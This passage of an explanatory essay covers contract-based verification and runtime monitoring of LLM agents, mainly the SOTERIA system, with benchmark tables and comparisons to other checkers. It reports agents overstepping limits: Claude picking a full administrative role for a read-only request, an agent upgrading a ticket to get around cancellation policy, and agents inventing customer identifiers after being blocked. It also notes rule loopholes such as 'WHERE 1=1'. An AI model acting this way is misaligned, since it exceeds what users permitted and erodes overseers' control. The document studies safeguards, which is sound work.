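The billing case is clearer. A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that gives full administrative control over the whole cloud account. That role would have let the user read the bills, but it would also have had many effects the user didn't request. The word "read-only" was already a frame condition excluding those effects, so more careful wording probably would not have prevented the attempt. Auto mode caught it by comparing the role with the request before Claude could assign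 the role.

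## Plan steps with machine-checked contracts

Contracts are one way to turn a sentence such as "delete only the backups that are old" into rules that a program can check. A contract gives a tool or a plan step a precondition, which must hold before it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. ChatHTN's verifier tasks checked declared effects in a similar way, but only inside a planner. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies contracts to an agent's plan and to the tool calls it makes while carrying out the plan.

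### From a policy document to formulas

The setup happens once for each domain, such as an airline's customer service. A language model reads the written policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of specification. Tool contracts cover single calls. A payment tool, for instance, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. Policy specifications cover the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of a reservation before cancelling it:

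∀ c : Cancel, ∃ f : NoFlown such that f ≺ c ∧ f.reservation = c.reservation ∧ f.result = true

In words, every cancellation c needs an earlier call f that checked the same reservation and confirmed that none of its flights had been flown. A specification can also require a value to come from a particular call, so that the agent takes a refund amount from the reservation record instead of making one up.

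He and colleagues then checked the drafts against each policy, clause by clause, to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The formulas apply to every later task in the same domain, so a person can review the rules once instead of looking for violations in each new plan.

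The manual check missed some mistakes, and he and his colleagues later corrected wrongly encoded rules and added absent ones while auditing their results. The published list still seems to have a gap. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula requires the payment to match either rate, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed. As printed, neither ties the rate to the reason, so an agent could pay the higher rate for a delay without violating either.

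### A plan that a program can reject

For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard, a condition on the data collected so far, determines whether the agent can take it. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, and a simplified policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

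1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. Let Σ(s) describe everything that can be true of the plan's data in state s. The verifier checks three properties:

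- Tool preconditions: if a transition with guard g calls tool a, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the precondition of a.
- Progress: every state must be reachable, and Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that at least one guard is always true.
- Policy compliance: every path to an end state must satisfy every policy specification.

The plan passes the progress check because "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the first guard were "less than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, and the verifier would reject the plan.

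The plan fails on policy compliance. For each tool that a specification mentions, the verifier keeps a log that exists only in the proof. On the path through step 4, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-status checks has none. The rule requires a check before every cancellation, so Dafny reports an error before the agent calls any tool. The path that stops at step 3 satisfies the rule because it cancels nothing.

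The planner receives a message naming the broken rule and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments. Adding a call to the flown-status check isn't enough, because the rule also requires the result to be true, so the new plan has to stop if the check finds that the customer has flown. Someone approving the sentence "Cancel the reservation if the booking is less than a day old" could easily overlook that the check was missing.

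The proof covers all refinements, since every run that follows a verified plan satisfies the specifications as long as the tools behave as their contracts state. It doesn't guarantee that any run reaches the customer's goal, because a verified plan may also end by refusing the request.

### Building plans from verified parts

Soteria also has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding, each with its own contract. The cancellation contract requires a valid reservation ID and guarantees that the reservation will be cancelled or, if the policy doesn't permit this, left unchanged. For the request "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner writes only a short parent plan that calls the two sub-plans.

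The verifier checks each sub-plan separately. When it verifies the parent plan, it checks that the sub-plan's precondition holds at the call and assumes the postcondition afterwards, without examining the sub-plan's steps. This is close to hierarchical planning, in that the contract works like an effect description and the sub-plan works like a decomposition method. The states and transitions define which runs carry out the plan.

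Writing plans this way made them easier to verify. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts when the library was available, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8.

The contract leaves out which calls the sub-plan makes. If a policy rule links a call in the parent to a call in the sub-plan, the parent's proof can account for that link only if the contract includes it. The monitor observes every call during the run, so it can still detect a violation.

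### During the run

By default, the agent receives the plan as a flowchart, which Soteria shortens as results arrive. The flowchart is only advice, and the agent may call any tool. Before each call, the monitor does the following:

1. It checks the tool's precondition.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and tests whether any specification would then be violated.
3. If it finds a problem, it blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent can use the flowchart to find another way forward.

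After a call, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition. If it doesn't hold, the contract was wrong and any proof based on it is unreliable, so the monitor ends the run. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking calls can't enforce these rules, so the verifier checks in advance that the plan includes the later action, and the monitor checks at the end of the run that it happened.

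Soteria's strict mode permits only the calls that the plan allows in its current state. Suppose the customer also wants to see reservation RES456, and the agent tries to look it up just before cancelling RES123. The default mode allows the lookup because it violates no specification, but the strict mode blocks it because the plan has no such step.

The strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the monitor, so its guarantees depend on the proof and on the software that holds the agent to the plan. The default mode's guarantees depend on the monitor and the specifications. If the planner runs out of attempts, the default mode lets the agent work from a partly verified plan, with warnings about the unproved rules.

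### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs that involve files, documents and terminal commands. They compared it with unguarded agents, a language model that judged each call, and two other monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without violating any specification. The table gives percentages of tasks, and its third column also counts tasks finished with violations.

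| Benchmark | Model | No guardrail, finished | No guardrail, success | Best baseline, success | Soteria, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
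| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

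Soteria's agents violated no specification in any of these tests. The baselines kept at most 93 per cent of tasks free of violations, and often far fewer. Soteria's 100 per cent is not very surprising, because its monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations, but it does show that the monitor worked as designed.

The success rates, which are more informative, were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. Soteria's agents also finished more of the airline and retail tasks than unguarded agents did. Much of the largest gain came from getting the agent to act. Without a guardrail, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human, whereas with a plan it made the required change every time.

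On Toolathlon, Haiku and Opus finished fewer tasks with the Soteria guardrail than without one. Their success rates still rose, because a successful run also had to follow rules such as reading a file back after writing it, and many unguarded runs had not. A user who doesn't care about that rule would have preferred some of the unguarded runs.

Most of the main results come from a single attempt at each task. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with a limit of three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan at each turn. With Opus, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80, but on Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, it fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

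A further experiment on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Each of the 50 tasks accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But verification alone clearly left most of the violations in place. A proof about a plan gives little assurance about a run that departs from it, which often happens even when software enforces the order of the steps. The monitor removed the remaining violations.

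Blocking calls without offering an alternative can leave an agent stuck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with two open-weight models in which a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer identifiers and tried again. Nobody has replicated these figures, and the survey gives them its lowest certainty rating. In He and colleagues' retail tests, Opus succeeded on 29.8 per cent of tasks with Agent Behavioral Contracts, compared with 46.5 per cent with no guardrail.

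### Harms outside the specifications

One unguarded airline run shows how much depends on the list of rules. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and say Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellations until the agent had checked whether any flights had been flown. But the published formulas don't appear to forbid the upgrade. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked up the reservation again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled would seem to satisfy all 24 formulas.

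The specifications also don't contain the customer's request. If the planner misread the request and wrote a plan to cancel RES456, and RES456 was eligible for cancellation, the plan could pass every check.

The Toolathlon rules would offer little protection to the server in the earlier example. They require the agent to list a directory before deleting a file, and they forbid deleting six types of file, such as spreadsheets and PDFs. If the backups and the database are files of other types, an agent that has listed a directory can carry out any of the 65 possible sequences of deletions without violating a rule. A run that wiped the server could therefore still achieve "100 per cent conformance". This isn't a flaw in He and colleagues' work, because they wrote the rules for other tasks.

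The administrator could add a rule:

∀ c : Delete, ∃ e : GetExpiry such that e ≺ c ∧ e.item = c.item ∧ e.result = expired

If last night's backup n and the live database d haven't expired, only 5 of the 65 sequences satisfy this rule: deleting nothing, deleting o1 or o2 alone, and deleting both in either order. Adding a postcondition that both expired backups are gone leaves the 2 sequences the administrator wants. The rule also prevents the agent from deleting the database and then restoring it, because the monitor checks every deletion, not just the final state.

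However, the rule mentions only the deletion tool, so an agent could still lose today's changes by restoring last night's backup over the live database. As with a refinement proof, the protection covers only what its author has named, so the administrator would need another rule for the restore tool. Somebody also has to make sure that GetExpiry reports the right dates, since Soteria assumes that tool contracts are accurate.

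### Weaker checks

Other systems check plan steps without proving anything about the whole plan. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, in which the planner writes tests for each subtask. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checks a household robot's actions against fixed rules. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to review a robot's plan in advance.

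| System | What it checks | When | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriMAP | The output of each subtask | After the subtask | Python code, or a language model following written criteria |
| SAGE | The precondition of each action | Before the action | About 250 lines of Python |
| VerifyLLM | Missing, redundant or misplaced actions | Before execution | A language model |

VeriMAP's tests resemble postconditions. If a subtask fails any test, the agent retries it up to three times by default, and if it still fails, the planner writes a new plan. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and a smaller model doing the subtasks, VeriMAP solved 40.5 per cent of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 28.4 per cent for a similar system with a general-purpose verifier and 36.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 alone. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6 per cent of questions on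 a research benchmark, compared with 84.4 per cent for the same model alone.

The Python tests are deterministic, but the model that wrote the plan also wrote the tests. If the model misidentifies n as an old backup, its test may require n to be deleted. The tests also run only after a subtask has finished, so they can catch a wrong answer to a maths problem in time to correct it, but they can't prevent a database from being deleted.

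SAGE's rules come from what the robot's actions require. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found it and have an empty hand. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds and no calls to a model. Across four models and 38 simulated tasks, the rules blocked 206 actions. For a planner with no other checks, the proportion of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. The gains for planners that already had more structure were smaller and not statistically significant. On a separate benchmark, the checks didn't improve how often plans achieved the right goal. Such preconditions exclude actions that can't be carried out, but not harmful actions that can, such as deleting the live database.

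People needn't write all the rules by hand. Bui and colleagues had a program infer preconditions from records of which actions had succeeded and failed, and it recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulator. This makes physical preconditions easier to obtain, but it wouldn't work for a rule that an action should succeed only with permission, because the records would show the action succeeding without permission.

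VerifyLLM first has a model translate the task into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens eventually or always. Another program checks that the formula is well formed. The model then goes through the plan, looking at a few neighbouring actions at a time, and moves, removes or adds actions. When Claude reviewed plans by a very small model, the average number of ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan. Without the temporal logic, the average was 9.8, so nearly all of the improvement came from the model's review. The number of missing actions hardly changed. Grigorev and colleagues counted errors by comparing each plan with a reference plan, without executing it, so a workable plan in a different order would have scored badly.

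The paper's example formula shows why the logic may have added so little. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula requires only that each action happen eventually, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

### Work without a rulebook

Airlines and shops have written policies that a team can turn into formulas. Research and software design have few such rules, and much of the work is finding out what to do next. This is a serious objection to relying on contracts for agents in general, and the survey by Dantas and colleagues largely supports it. Methods that verify a whole workflow in advance need it to be finite and already specified, while most deployed agents plan as they go. The verified systems in the survey handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Monitors can follow an agent that changes its plan, but they can't assess actions it hasn't chosen yet.

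Writing the specifications is another obstacle, because it takes experts and language models can't reliably replace them. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into PDDL were well formed, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do much better, and the survey again gives this evidence its lowest certainty rating. A wrong translation is worse than a failed one because it can lead a verifier to approve an unsafe plan.

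Soteria, which the survey's main search in May 2026 didn't include, weakens one part of the objection. It verifies plans that a model has just written for a particular request, so nobody has to specify the workflow in advance. But it rejects any plan that contains a loop, and debugging or running experiments usually means trying something, looking at the result and trying again. The agent could ask for a new plan each time, but then each proof would cover only one round.

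A plan in Soteria can also hand a decision to a language model and attach a contract to the answer. In the paper's example, the model chooses flights for a group, and the contract requires at least one flight, with enough seats on each. The contract leaves the model to judge whether the flights suit the passengers. A similar contract for a research agent's literature search could require every listed paper to exist, but could not easily require the list to contain the right papers. VeriMAP's tests follow the same pattern. Basic programming tasks had an average of 8.7 tests in code and 1.8 in words, while question-answering tasks had 0.3 in code and 7.4 in words.

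A specification can still be useful without describing the goal. Even if nobody can define a good software design, a rule can keep the agent out of certain directories or stop it from deleting certain resources. Some of the Toolathlon rules do this, but they can be shallow. One requires every database query that deletes rows to contain the word WHERE, which normally limits the deletion to particular rows, but a query ending in "WHERE 1=1" satisfies the rule and deletes them all. Another forbids deleting resources from any part of a computing cluster whose name contains "prod". A rule like this could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's production database if it had covered the tool the agent used and the company had named its systems consistently.
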